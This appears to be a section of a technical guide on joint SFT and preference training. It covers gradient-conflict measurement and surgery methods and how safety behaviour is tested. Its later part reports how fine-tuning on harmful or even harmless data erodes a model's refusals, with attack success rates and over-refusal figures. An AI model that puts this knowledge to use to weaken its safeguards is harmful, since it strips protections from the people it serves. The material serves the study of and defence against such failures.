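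In practice, a short return to maths worked better than any reversal. It brought accuracy back to 66.0%, with the other subjects nearly unchanged.

### Does the metric predict harm?

Jiang and colleagues tested whether a lower conflict reading means a better final model. Many models that both interpret and generate images are designed to reduce conflict between the two tasks. The team built a miniature version, a transformer with a few million parameters that answers questions about coloured grids and draws grids from descriptions. It needed little enough compute that they could train it 63 times, once for each combination of seven ways of combining the gradients, three data mixes and three seeds.

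Conflict a quarter of the way through training was a poor predictor of the final score, which was the average accuracy on the two tasks. The rank correlation between the size of the conflict and the final score was −0.20, with a 95% interval from −0.46 to +0.08. The two methods with the highest conflict rates had the two highest average scores. One method failed completely at drawing even though its cosine and conflict rate looked normal.

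Training loss correlated more strongly with the final score, with a rank correlation of −0.42 at the same early point and −0.93 at the end of training. The norm ratio also seemed informative, but mainly because it distinguished the runs that never learned to draw. Among runs that did learn, its correlation with the final score was 0.02.

The team then removed the conflict by projecting one task's gradient away from the other's. The average score fell by 0.002, compared with a spread of 0.037 between seeds.

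This is good evidence against treating the conflict rate as a target, but there was very little conflict to remove. Its average size before the intervention was 0.005, on a scale where 1 is complete opposition. The projection also shrank positive cosines, so it reduced agreement between the gradients as well as conflict. With 63 runs, the study could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.36.

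Results were similar for two preference objectives in a larger model. In *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, Rao and Rachuri (2026) used DPO to train Janus-Pro, a model for images and text, on understanding and generation together. According to Jiang and colleagues' summary, the gradients were nearly at right angles, and none of the seven training strategies or two methods applied after training improved image generation.

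The strongest evidence on the other side also uses Janus-Pro, but with ordinary next-token losses instead of DPO. Zhang and Tang (2026) found an average cosine of −0.13 between the understanding and generation gradients in *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models*. They also ran the one-step test, measuring how a step along the generation gradient changed the understanding loss. The predicted and observed changes had a correlation of 0.84.

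They also broke the inner product down into pairs of tokens, one from each task. In about 68% of the pairs, the two tokens opposed each other. The negative products summed to 2.68 in magnitude and the positive ones to 1.42, so the two tasks also helped each other at many points.

In the paper's comparison, joint training scored lower than single-task training on all five benchmarks, with drops ranging from 0.7 points on a test of object hallucination to 2.2 points on two harder tests of understanding. However, on at least four of the benchmarks, the joint scores are identical to those the paper lists for the released Janus-Pro model. The comparison may therefore be between the released model and copies with extra training on one task, and that extra training could explain the gap.

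Zhang and Tang's correlation of 0.84 is consistent with the weak correlations in the audit by Jiang and colleagues. A first-order estimate should predict the result of one small step, and a correlation near zero would have suggested a faulty measurement or too long a step. The final model depends on thousands of steps, in which later updates can repair earlier damage and curvature can cause damage that cosines don't measure. The one-step test is the right way to check the measurement, but matched runs and held-out losses are better evidence of whether joint training is hurting an objective.

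## Correcting conflicting gradients

When the SFT and preference gradients oppose each other, a team can alter them before the optimiser uses them. The best-known methods for this gradient surgery are PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad. With only two objectives, each method in effect chooses a new preference weight at every step, so it is worth using only if a changing weight works better than a well-chosen fixed one.

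### PCGrad

The directions that lower the SFT and preference losses fastest are d_S = −g_S and d_P = −g_P. In a two-parameter example with d_S = (3, 0) and d_P = (−0.5, 1), their inner product is −1.5 and their cosine is −0.45. Their plain sum is (2.5, 1), and its inner product with d_P is −0.25. A small step of size α along the sum therefore lowers the SFT loss by 7.5α but raises the preference loss by 0.25α.

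PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", is the method that Yu and colleagues proposed in 2020:

1. Compute d_S · d_P. If it is zero or positive, use the plain sum.
2. If it is negative, remove from each direction the part that opposes the other:

   d_S′ = d_S − (d_S · d_P / |d_P|²) d_P

   d_P′ = d_P − (d_S · d_P / |d_S|²) d_S

3. Step along d_S′ + d_P′.

In the example, d_S′ is (2.4, 1.2) and d_P′ is (0, 1), so the step follows their sum, (2.4, 2.2), and lowers both losses. With two objectives, the corrected step always lowers both losses to first order, unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, in which case both corrected directions are zero and training stops.

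Yu and colleagues proved that, for convex losses and small enough steps, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the summed loss or to a point where the cosine between the gradients is −1. As shown earlier, the gradients point in opposite directions at the minimum of any weighted sum of the losses, unless both are zero. PCGrad can therefore stop at a trade-off between the losses that nobody chose, although batch noise makes a cosine of exactly −1 unlikely in practice.

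A second theorem gives conditions under which one PCGrad step reaches a lower total loss than one plain step. The curvature must be high, the step must be large, and the cosine must be no higher than

−2 |d_S| |d_P| / (|d_S|² + |d_P|²)

This threshold is the negative of the measure of similarity in length introduced earlier, which equals 1 for gradients of equal length. The example fails this condition because its cosine of −0.45 is above the threshold of −0.65. The condition on step size requires a step of at least 2/L, where L bounds how fast the gradient can change, but the convergence theorem allows at most 1/L. The proved advantage therefore applies only at learning rates too high for the convergence guarantee, where the obvious alternative to PCGrad is to lower the learning rate. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so PCGrad may also help when they are not met.

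### MGDA

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) is older, and Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted it to deep networks. It looks for the shortest vector among all mixtures of the two directions:

minimise |a d_S + (1 − a) d_P|² over a between 0 and 1

For two objectives the answer has a closed form,

a = (|d_P|² − d_S · d_P) / |d_S − d_P|²

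with values below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearest end. In the example a is 2.75/13.25, or 0.21, and the step follows (0.23, 0.79). Its inner product with each direction is 0.68, so both losses fall at the same rate.

If the shortest vector is zero, the model is at a Pareto stationary point, where no small step can improve both losses to first order. Otherwise, MGDA's step improves both. Like PCGrad, MGDA gives no control over which compromise it reaches.

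MGDA can stop too early in a run with DPO, because it gives more weight to the shorter gradient and DPO's gradient shrinks as the model learns its pairs. Once that gradient reaches zero, the shortest mixture is also zero, and MGDA stops even if the SFT loss could still fall. Dividing each gradient by its length first removes the bias towards the shorter one. But the shortest mixture of two vectors of equal length is always half of each, so MGDA then becomes equal-norm weighting, which has the same problem as GradNorm with pairs the model has already learned.

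### CAGrad

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, wanted a method that ends where ordinary training would. CAGrad starts from the average direction d_0 = (d_S + d_P)/2. It searches a ball around d_0 for the step that does most for whichever objective gains least:

maximise min(d_S · d, d_P · d) over d, subject to |d − d_0| ≤ c |d_0|

The constant c sets the size of the ball. Searching over every parameter would be impractical, but the solution has the form

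d = d_0 + c |d_0| d_w / |d_w|, with d_w = w d_S + (1 − w) d_P

Only the number w, between 0 and 1, is unknown, and it is the value that minimises d_w · d_0 + c |d_0| |d_w|.

In the example, d_0 is (1.25, 0.5). With c = 0.5, the preference objective gains less than SFT even after the largest correction in its favour, so w is 0, the step follows (0.95, 1.10), and both losses fall. With c = 0.05, the ball is too small to correct the conflict, and the preference loss would still rise. At c = 0, CAGrad is ordinary gradient descent on the average loss, and it approaches MGDA as c grows.

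Liu and colleagues proved that CAGrad converges to a stationary point of the average loss for any c below 1 and a small enough step size. Plain training moves toward the same kind of point, so CAGrad mainly changes the path taken, which can matter. On a two-parameter test problem with steep valleys, plain descent got stuck from two of five starting points, while PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad reached the Pareto set from all five.

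### The weight behind each step

Each of these steps is a sum of positive multiples of d_S and d_P, so each is equivalent to using some preference weight. The table shows that weight for the example. The last two columns show how much each loss falls per unit of step size, and a negative number means the loss rises.

| Method | Step | Equivalent λ | Fall in SFT loss | Fall in preference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
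| Plain sum, λ = 1 | (2.5, 1) | 1 | 7.5 | −0.25 |
| Plain sum, λ = 2 | (2, 2) | 2 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| PCGrad | (2.4, 2.2) | 1.9 | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.95, 1.10) | 2.2 | 2.8 | 0.63 |
| MGDA | (0.23, 0.79) | 3.8 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Any fixed weight between 1.2 and 6 would improve both losses here. The steps also differ in length, but changing the learning rate can make up for that.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, proved the general version for PCGrad, which is equivalent to rescaling each loss at every step. With three or more tasks the scales also depend on the random order of the projections. For two objectives they follow from the formulas above. Let R be |d_S|/|d_P| and let k be the size of the negative cosine. PCGrad then multiplies the preference weight by

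(1 + Rk) / (1 + k/R)

If the two gradients have the same length, R and this factor are both 1, and PCGrad takes a longer step in the same direction as the plain sum. A team that has already chosen λ to make the weighted gradients equally long would gain only a higher effective learning rate from PCGrad. If the gradients are nearly at right angles, k is close to 0 and the factor is close to 1 unless their lengths differ enormously. The factor approaches R, which amounts to equal-norm weighting, only when k approaches 1.

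A changing weight could still have an advantage, because the range of weights that improves both losses moves during training. A constant λ may be inside that range early on and outside it later. But a run can end well without improving both losses at every step, so this advantage matters only if the finished model is better.

### What correction costs

These methods need a separate gradient for each objective, whereas a summed loss needs only one. If the SFT examples and preference pairs come from separate batches, both batches have to pass through the network anyway, so the methods mostly just use more memory. Ordinary training adds both gradients into one buffer, while gradient surgery needs a second buffer to keep them separate. If both losses use the same chosen response, as in ORPO, computing separate gradients also takes an extra backward pass. The second buffer is much smaller with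 LoRA.

Sener and Koltun run MGDA with a single backward pass, but their method relies on a shared encoder with separate output layers for each task. A language model trained with SFT and DPO uses every layer for both objectives. Liu and colleagues reduce the computation CAGrad needs by calculating gradients for only some of the tasks at each step, but this saves little when there are only two tasks.

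Measured slowdowns vary with the number of tasks. Kurin and colleagues found PCGrad about 35 times slower than a plain sum on a 40-task problem but only 30% slower on Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset with two tasks.

PCGrad is also sensitive to batch noise. Unrelated gradients have a negative inner product about half the time, so PCGrad will often correct conflicts that exist only in the current batch. Noise also makes real conflict look smaller, as in the earlier example where a true cosine of −0.5 appeared as −0.016. At that measured cosine, if the SFT gradient is three times as long as the preference gradient, PCGrad would raise the preference weight by about 4%.

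Yu and colleagues pass the corrected gradient to the optimiser, but Adam can then undo the correction. Suppose Adam's scaling shrinks the second entry of the PCGrad step to a quarter, relative to the first, so that (2.4, 2.2) becomes (2.4, 0.55). The inner product with d_P is then −0.65, and the preference loss rises. Momentum also dilutes the correction, because at the common setting of 0.9 the current gradient makes up only a tenth of the running average that Adam follows. Running the one-step test described earlier with Adam's actual update shows how much of the correction remains.

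### The dispute over weighted sums

In the original experiments on Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, Yu and colleagues reported that PCGrad learned all ten tasks in the smaller set and about 70% of the fifty in the larger one, while plain joint training learned fewer than half in both. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset split into 20 tasks, adding PCGrad to a specialised architecture raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%.

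Two papers from 2022 questioned whether such gains come from handling conflict. Kurin and colleagues compared PCGrad, MGDA and several similar methods with a plain sum of the task losses, with every weight equal to 1. They gave all the methods standard regularisation, such as dropout and weight decay, and chose models on validation data. None of the specialised methods consistently beat the plain sum across three image benchmarks and Meta-World.

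On CelebA, with 40 facial attributes to predict, the error was 9.1% for the plain sum, 9.07% for PCGrad and 9.78% for MGDA. On Meta-World, the plain sum matched PCGrad on the ten-task set after it was given a larger replay buffer and better reward scaling. PCGrad was slightly ahead on the fifty-task set, but not significantly. A run on that set took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA.

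They suggest that the specialised methods act as regularisers. In a CelebA experiment without explicit regularisation, training with the plain sum brought the training losses close to their minimum and then overfitted. The other methods mostly delayed the overfitting, and stopping the plain run early gave comparable accuracy. Optimisation was therefore not the bottleneck, although the specialised methods were designed to improve it. The experiment had only three runs per method, so it could have missed a small difference.

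Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the weights instead of fixing them at 1. They trained small models to translate English into French and one other language (Chinese, German or Romanian). For each pair of target languages, they traced the trade-off curve of weighted sums with 54 models, covering nine weightings and six learning rates. They gave PCGrad, MGDA, GradNorm and two other methods the same number of training steps and searched over learning rates for each method.

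With Chinese and German, every specialised method fell on the same trade-off curve as the weighted sums, and in most runs its weights barely changed during training. With Romanian, which had 610,000 training examples compared with 41 million for French, one fixed weighting of about 30 to 70 gave the best test loss on both languages. The specialised methods kept their weights nearly equal and generalised worse.

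Xin and colleagues also found that searching only three widely spaced learning rates produced six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the random seed. A new method can therefore appear to win because its search happened to include better learning rates. For CelebA, published errors for the plain sum range from 8.71% to 9.99%, a spread much larger than the usual gap between methods.

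The two papers differ on whether the weights need tuning. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights sufficient, even on Cityscapes, where one loss is about ten times as large as the other. On the same dataset, Xin and colleagues found most of the best trade-offs with a weight below 0.2 on the larger loss. For SFT and DPO, whose gradients can differ greatly in length, it is safer to assume the weights need tuning.

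The strongest reply is that tuning the weights takes too much computation. Sener and Koltun had already cited this problem with grid search as a reason to use MGDA, and Xin and colleagues concede that their own search is computationally prohibitive. With 40 tasks and five candidate values for each weight, a full grid search is impossible, while PCGrad needs only a search over learning rates. A second reply is that weighted sums can miss some compromises, as discussed earlier, although CAGrad's guarantee is of convergence to the same stationary points as a weighted sum.

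With two objectives, the argument that searching for weights takes too much compute is much weaker, because there is only one ratio to search and five runs cover a wide range. PCGrad also ends at one point on the trade-off curve, so a team that wants a different balance still has to adjust weights. In the translation experiments, whether MGDA or PCGrad did better depended on how heavily each language was weighted in the evaluation. Xin and colleagues also found that the extra computation was better used on a deeper model. Computing separate gradients slowed training from 11.5 to 4.8 steps per second, while a plain weighted sum on a model four times as deep ran at 5.5 steps per second and improved translation into both languages.

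Later evidence is mixed. In the audit of small image-and-text models described earlier, removing conflict changed the average score by much less than changing the random seed did. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis, reports a more favourable result. It merges the gradients from several paraphrases of an instruction by resolving disagreements in sign for each parameter. In fully fine-tuned models, this nearly halved the variation in results between paraphrases of the same example, with little loss of accuracy. But the cosines between those gradients were consistently positive, so the benefit did not come from removing gradient conflict as defined here.

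### Three attempts on language models

*GTA* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to SFT plus preference training. It trains models to classify text by writing a quick guess, then some reasoning, then a final answer. SFT trains the guess, while GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, trains the reasoning and final answer. Both losses have a weight of 1. When their gradients conflict, the update uses only the GRPO loss.

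This rule is much blunter than PCGrad. It applies only when the two gradients conflict, which means that a small step on the reinforcement learning loss alone raises the SFT loss. If the gradients were unrelated, the rule would discard the SFT gradient at about half of all steps, which is roughly the same as halving its weight.

GTA outperformed both SFT and GRPO alone. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, its accuracy on a dataset of emotions in tweets was 92.45%, against 91.35% for SFT and 82.50% for GRPO. Across four datasets and three models, its lead over SFT ranged from 0.1 to 1.3 points. The supervised guess clearly helps, since accuracy on one dataset fell from 61.58% to 57.42% when Zeng and colleagues trained the guess with reinforcement learning instead of SFT. However, they did not compare GTA with a weighted sum, tuned or untuned, and never ran it without the conflict rule,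 so their experiments don't show whether the rule helps.

*RACO*, which has a much better baseline, is a version of CAGrad for two DPO losses, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) presented it at ICML in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. The user gives each loss a weight, and the weighted sum of the gradients replaces CAGrad's average. RACO then clips each objective's share of the correction so that it doesn't exceed the user's weight for that objective.

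Suppose the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the unclipped correction would mix the gradients equally. Clipping changes the mix from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.2, so the lower-weighted objective's share of the correction falls from 50% to 29%. The algorithm then restores the correction to its full length, so clipping has no effect when the correction uses only one objective's gradient, which is the case where overcorrection would be worst. Chen and colleagues proved that RACO converges to stationary points of the user's weighted loss, which plain weighted training also aims for.

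One experiment used about 93,000 pairs of summaries, with quality and brevity as the two objectives. RACO reached better trade-offs than a weighted sum of the DPO losses at the same five weights, from 0.2 to 0.8. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all the methods improved quality on a Llama model, but only RACO also improved brevity.

The score used in that test makes the result harder to interpret. It averages σ of the difference in log-probability between the preferred and rejected summaries. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was also the longer one, so the two objectives required opposite rankings. The two scores on such a pair always add up to 1, so their sum can rise only through the remaining 40%, where the objectives agree and their gradients don't conflict.

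On safety data, RACO also gave better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness in most settings. With priority on harmlessness, GPT-5.1 judged RACO's answers better than the baselines' in 79% of comparisons in one setting but only 43% in another. RACO's five-weight baseline is the closest of the three to a tuned weighted sum. RACO had an extra hyperparameter, though, c, which the team chose separately for different groups of models, from 0.4 to 0.8. The five weights also cover only values of λ from 0.25 to 4, and the best ratio could lie outside that range if the gradients differ greatly in length.

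*CORD* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) combines reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a teacher scores each token the model writes. The teacher was the same model with written advice added to its prompt. *CORD* trained agents to do simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). The method leaves one "protected" gradient unchanged and removes the part of the other that opposes it. Two safety methods, SafeGrad and OGPSA, also use this kind of one-sided projection.

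The choice of protected objective strongly affects the result. In the two-parameter example, protecting SFT gives a step along (3, 1), which raises the preference loss by 0.5 per unit of step size, twice as much as the plain sum. Protecting the preference objective gives a step along (1.9, 2.2), which improves both objectives. Removing the opposing part of the other gradient is equivalent to adding more of the protected gradient, so protecting an objective that already dominates increases its dominance.

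The measurement that motivated CORD came from a shopping run, where 48.2% of gradient records showed conflict. That is about the chance level, so it is not evidence that the gradients systematically oppose each other. CORD still usually improved success rates. The table compares it with plain addition for three existing training recipes on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. GRPO alone reached 71.3% on household tasks and 59.2% on shopping.

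| Recipe | Household, sum | Household, CORD | Shopping, sum | Shopping, CORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-SD | 76.4 | 77.9 | 55.8 | 59.4 |
| GRPO+OPSD | 65.0 | 80.9 | 64.8 | 64.5 |
| SDAR | 73.8 | 77.7 | 60.7 | 64.6 |

The baseline was a weighted sum that used each recipe's fixed distillation weight, between 0.001 and 0.01, without tuning it. The largest gain over it, 15.9 points, came in the one household run where the baseline did worse than GRPO without distillation. Setting the weight to zero in that run would have recovered 6 of those points, so a poorly chosen weight may explain much of the gain.

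Each result also comes from a single training run, and the reported spread covers only repeated evaluations of the same model. Yu, Wang and colleagues report one CORD configuration on the shopping task twice, from separate sets of trained models, with success rates of 61.85% and 55.55%. That 6.3-point gap exceeds all but the largest gain in the table.

PCGrad was also tested on the shopping task, where it had the highest success rate of any method (63.1%) at a distillation weight of 0.001. At 0.005, its success rate fell to 58.9%, below every version of CORD. The weight evidently still needed tuning with PCGrad.

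A smaller experiment is consistent with the concern about batch noise. The team continued training from the same household checkpoint with 32, 64 or 128 responses per update. Plain addition scored 52.5%, 59.1% and 61.8%, respectively, while CORD with reinforcement learning protected stayed between 57.3% and 58.1%. Projection helped with the smallest batches and hurt with the largest. These were also single runs, and larger batches meant fewer updates, so the pattern is only suggestive.

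### When correction is worth trying

None of these studies shows gradient surgery beating a properly tuned weighted sum of SFT and preference losses. By default, practitioners should tune λ and the learning rate first, and consider gradient correction only if matched runs still show that joint training harms an objective.

Logs from an ordinary run can show whether PCGrad would have much effect. With a batch cosine of −0.02 and an SFT gradient three times as long as the weighted preference gradient, PCGrad would raise the preference weight by about 5%. That is far smaller than the steps in a sensible search over λ, so PCGrad isn't worth implementing in this case. With a cosine of −0.4 and a fivefold difference in length, it would multiply the weight by 2.8. If that factor is steady, a larger fixed λ will have the same effect with less computation. If it varies widely between stages of training,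 a fixed weight can't match it, and PCGrad could plausibly help.

CAGrad is the better first choice if the team has a particular balance in mind, because its guarantee holds for the chosen weights once they replace the equal average, as in RACO. One-sided projection makes sense if one objective, such as refusing harmful requests, must not get worse and the team can accept slower progress on the other. It protects that objective only to first order, on the current batch, and before Adam rescales the step. Trying either method takes the fewest resources on a model trained with LoRA.

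A fair trial needs equal tuning, several seeds, and a control that all three language-model studies lack. The control is a second run trained on a plain sum, with λ fixed at the average of the values implied by each step of the corrected run. If the second run does as well, the correction helped only by providing a better weight, and later runs can use that weight without computing the extra gradients.

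## Testing whether safety behaviour survives

A single-stage run can lower both of its losses and still produce a less safe model, because neither loss measures safety separately. Three behaviours are at risk. The model should refuse harmful requests, such as for help making a weapon. It should answer harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Researchers call refusing these requests over-refusal. The model should also be honest, which includes admitting what it doesn't know and correcting a user who is wrong.

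Safety training can make a model less willing to answer harmless prompts. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), DPO on safety pairs after SFT raised a model's rate of safe responses to WildChat, a set of real user prompts, from 86.0% to 94.2%. But on XSTest, whose harmless prompts sound unsafe, the share it answered fell from 91.8% to 80.7%. With a more common way of selecting the pairs, safety reached 100% and the share of XSTest prompts answered dropped as low as 51.8%.

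### How an average hides a safety loss

Suppose safety pairs make up 2% of the preference data, and a team compares a two-stage model with a single-stage model on 10,000 held-out pairs. The table gives invented ranking accuracies.

| Pairs | Two-stage | Single-stage |
|---|---|---|
| 9,800 general pairs | 70% | 71% |
| 200 safety pairs | 95% | 55% |
| All 10,000 pairs | 70.5% | 70.7% |

The single-stage model has the better overall score, but it ranks safety pairs little better than chance. Without the gain on general pairs, its overall score would have been only 0.8 points lower than the two-stage model's, a difference easily mistaken for variation between seeds. On the 200 safety pairs alone, the standard error is at most 3.5 points, so a 40-point drop is far too large to be sampling error.

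The training loss is also an average. An update that raises the loss by 0.70 on every safety pair and lowers it by 0.015 on every other pair slightly reduces the average preference loss, so it counts as an improvement. Raising λ doesn't help, because it multiplies the loss on both kinds of pair by the same factor. Safety pairs need a larger weight than other pairs, or the dataset needs more of them.

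Even a separate safety score can mislead if it measures whether the model ranks a refusal above a compliant answer. Suppose a model gives a refusal a probability of 10% and spreads the other 90% evenly over 900 compliant answers. Each compliant answer has a probability of 0.1%, so the model ranks the refusal far above any one of them, but it still complies nine times out of ten. DPO could reduce the probability of the single rejected answer in a preference pair to zero and hardly change how often the model complies.

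*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to use DPO on a Brazilian Portuguese model with a billion parameters. None of them stopped the model from complying with harmful requests. Its developers concluded that the training margin compares two fixed texts, whereas the model's behaviour depends largely on the first token it generates when it writes freely. They advise against treating the margin or training accuracy as a sign of success without testing free generation.

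The choice of safety benchmark also matters. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports how much refusal two versions of a model lost when DPO on general human preferences followed SFT. One version finished pretraining on ordinary web text and the other on safety-related text. The figures are in percentage points, averaged over three seeds.

| Benchmark | Web version | Safety version |
|---|---|---|
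| AdvBench | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| BeaverTails | 10.2 | 7.7 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 15.5 | 11.7 |

AdvBench consists of blunt harmful instructions, which most aligned models refuse easily, so a team that tested only on it would have seen almost none of the damage to refusals. The preference pairs came from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, so ordinary preference data can weaken refusals learned during SFT.

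### Harmful examples in the training data

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurements of conflict between a task and safety. It studies the case where a company fine-tunes a model on data uploaded by customers. Some of the examples may answer harmful requests, so the company adds a small set of trusted refusals to counteract them. The table shows the cosine between the gradients of the customer's task and the safety objective.

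| Harmful share of customer data | Cosine |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02 |
| 25% | −0.05 |
| 50% | −0.09 |
| 75% | −0.13 |
| 100% | −0.16 |

Without harmful examples, the task and safety gradients were nearly orthogonal. When a quarter of the data was harmful, the cosine between them stayed negative throughout training, and it fell steadily as the harmful share rose. Chance would not explain either pattern, so they are stronger evidence of real conflict than the near-chance conflict rates reported for other combinations of objectives. This conflict is unsurprising, because answering a harmful request directly contradicts refusing it.

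SafeGrad uses the one-sided projection described earlier, with safety as the protected objective. Yi and colleagues tested it on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, with 1,000 customer examples and 100 trusted safety examples. The benign task was to label the sentiment of film reviews. The table gives percentages.

| Method | Unsafe answers, 5% harmful data | Unsafe answers, 25% harmful data | Task accuracy, 25% harmful data |
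|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 34.9 | 53.8 | 94.0 |
| SFT with safety examples mixed in | 3.1 | 37.5 | 94.3 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 4.2 | 93.9 |

The last two rows differ in more than projection. SafeGrad also replaces the SFT loss on refusals with a KL divergence, which keeps the model's output distribution on harmful prompts close to the original model's. With 20% harmful data, simple mixing gave 32.7% unsafe answers, projection with an ordinary SFT safety loss gave 11.7%, and projection with the KL loss gave 4.4%. The KL loss also needed fewer examples. Training on only ten refusals gave 4.6% unsafe answers with the KL loss and 31.5% with the SFT loss.

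The safety weights differ too. Mixing 100 safety examples into 1,000 task examples gives safety about a tenth of the task's weight. SafeGrad draws a separate safety batch at every step and weights the two gradients equally. The experiments don't include a plain sum of the same two losses at equal weight, so the effect of projection can't be separated from that of a tenfold larger safety weight.

At a cosine of −0.05, with gradients of equal length, projection is equivalent to raising the safety weight by 5%, so it probably matters only in some conditions. Its effect is larger when the safety gradient is much shorter than the task gradient. The KL gradient, for example, is zero at the start, when the model still equals the original, and remains small while the model stays close to it. Projection might prevent drift during this period that a fixed weight would correct only later.

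For a single-stage run, the practical lesson is to check the SFT examples for answers that comply with harmful requests. Removing those answers removes the source of the conflict, but it may not be enough to preserve refusals.

### Protecting abilities from safety training

OGPSA protects the opposite side. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, treat general abilities as the thing to preserve and alter the safety gradient instead:

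1. Choose small reference datasets for the abilities to protect. The main experiments used one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness.
2. Compute a gradient on each, using up to about 200 examples, and find the subspace that these gradients span.
3. Remove the part of every safety gradient that lies in this subspace, then update the model with what remains.
4. Recompute the subspace regularly, every 5 steps for DPO and every 30 for SFT.

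SafeGrad changes the task gradient only when it conflicts with the safety gradient. OGPSA removes the shared part of the safety gradient even when the two gradients agree, so it loses some updates that would help both objectives. To first order, its updates neither harm nor improve the protected abilities.

Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples, using SFT and then DPO. The table shows selected scores, where higher is better.

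| Test | Original model | SFT, then DPO | With OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (safety) | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| WildChat (safety) | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |
| Stereotype (safety) | 89.9 | 72.6 | 88.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

OGPSA recovered much of the lost ability to follow instructions, but the model became less safe on StrongReject and WildChat. With DPO alone, the StrongReject score fell further, from 97.7 to 85.9. Developers who cannot accept more harmful answers should therefore protect the safety gradient. OGPSA suits a model that already refuses harmful requests reliably but has become less useful.

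The headline result is another average that obscures large differences between benchmarks. Sun and colleagues report that OGPSA raised the "average gain" for this Llama model from 19.74% to 32.98%, where the gain is the mean of the *relative* changes from the original model on ten benchmarks. Because the original model answered only 1.9% of SimpleQA questions correctly, a rise from 0.3% to 3.3% there adds 15.8 points to the average, more than the total improvement of 13.2. The fall on WildChat subtracts 8.6 points. Sun and colleagues advise reading the individual scores.

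OGPSA also protects only what its reference data cover. In a DPO experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, safety training lowered the SimpleQA score from 3.3% to 1.6%. Protecting helpfulness alone brought it back only to 1.9%, while protecting truthfulness as well restored it fully. SimpleQA measures factual accuracy, which is only one part of honesty, but the result suggests that a helpfulness objective won't automatically preserve honesty.

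One baseline, which is closer to joint training than OGPSA is, mixed 10,000 general examples from UltraFeedback with the safety examples. On the Llama model trained with SFT, this lowered the WildChat score from 50.0 to 14.4 and the StrongReject score from 97.3 to 71.4. The mixed run processed about six times as many tokens, so a shortage of safety training is unlikely to explain the drop. The general examples appear to have counteracted the safety examples, which would be negative transfer on safety. However, both kinds of example used the same loss, and the team did not measure gradients for this baseline.

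### Harmless data can break refusals too

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether filtering out conflicting examples is enough to keep a model safe. They used fine-tuning data with no harmful content and three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: the released model and two given additional training, one on 256 safety examples and the other on 10,000. Both versions with additional training refused every request in HEx-PHI, a set of harmful prompts. The team then fine-tuned each of the three versions on 100 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions, for five passes in batches of 20, or 25 updates in total.

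They compared random examples with low-conflict examples selected by two existing methods. The first method ranks examples by how closely their gradients resemble those of harmful training data and selects the least similar. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely.

| Version | Random | Low-conflict, method 1 | Low-conflict, method 2 |
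|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| 256 safety examples | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| 10,000 safety examples | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Choosing low-conflict examples reduced the damage in five of six cases, by as much as 28.8 points. But the attack success rate stayed above 52% in every case, and in one case the selected examples did more harm than random ones. Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict affects how badly safety fails, but that safety can fail without it.

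That conclusion holds for conflict as the selection methods measure it. Both methods choose examples before fine-tuning, but gradients change as the model trains, so some conflict may have developed after the examples were chosen. Alternatively, the steps may have been large enough for curvature to cause the damage. The experiment does rule out a few unusual examples as the cause of the whole problem, so filtering the data is not a sufficient defence.

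The training was also aggressive enough to reduce general knowledge. With random examples, the released Llama model's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 68.6% to 55.0% in only 25 updates. A lower learning rate might have preserved both knowledge and refusals. The loss of safety is easier to separate from the loss of knowledge on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where MMLU fell by less than five points while the attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

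Guo and colleagues argue instead that the model still recognises harmful requests after fine-tuning, but that its last layers no longer turn this recognition into a refusal. A measure of curvature for refusals rose 11.2-fold in one part of the final layer, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. They also restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing by copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one. This result is weak evidence, because so little computation remains after the final layer that copying its activations largely amounts to copying the answer's first token.

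Refusals came back easily, which is better evidence that the model had not lost the underlying ability. After the 100-example run, training on ten safety examples reduced the attack success rate to 0%, and after a run on 5,000 examples, 50 safety examples were enough. For the version with 256 safety examples, starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9%.

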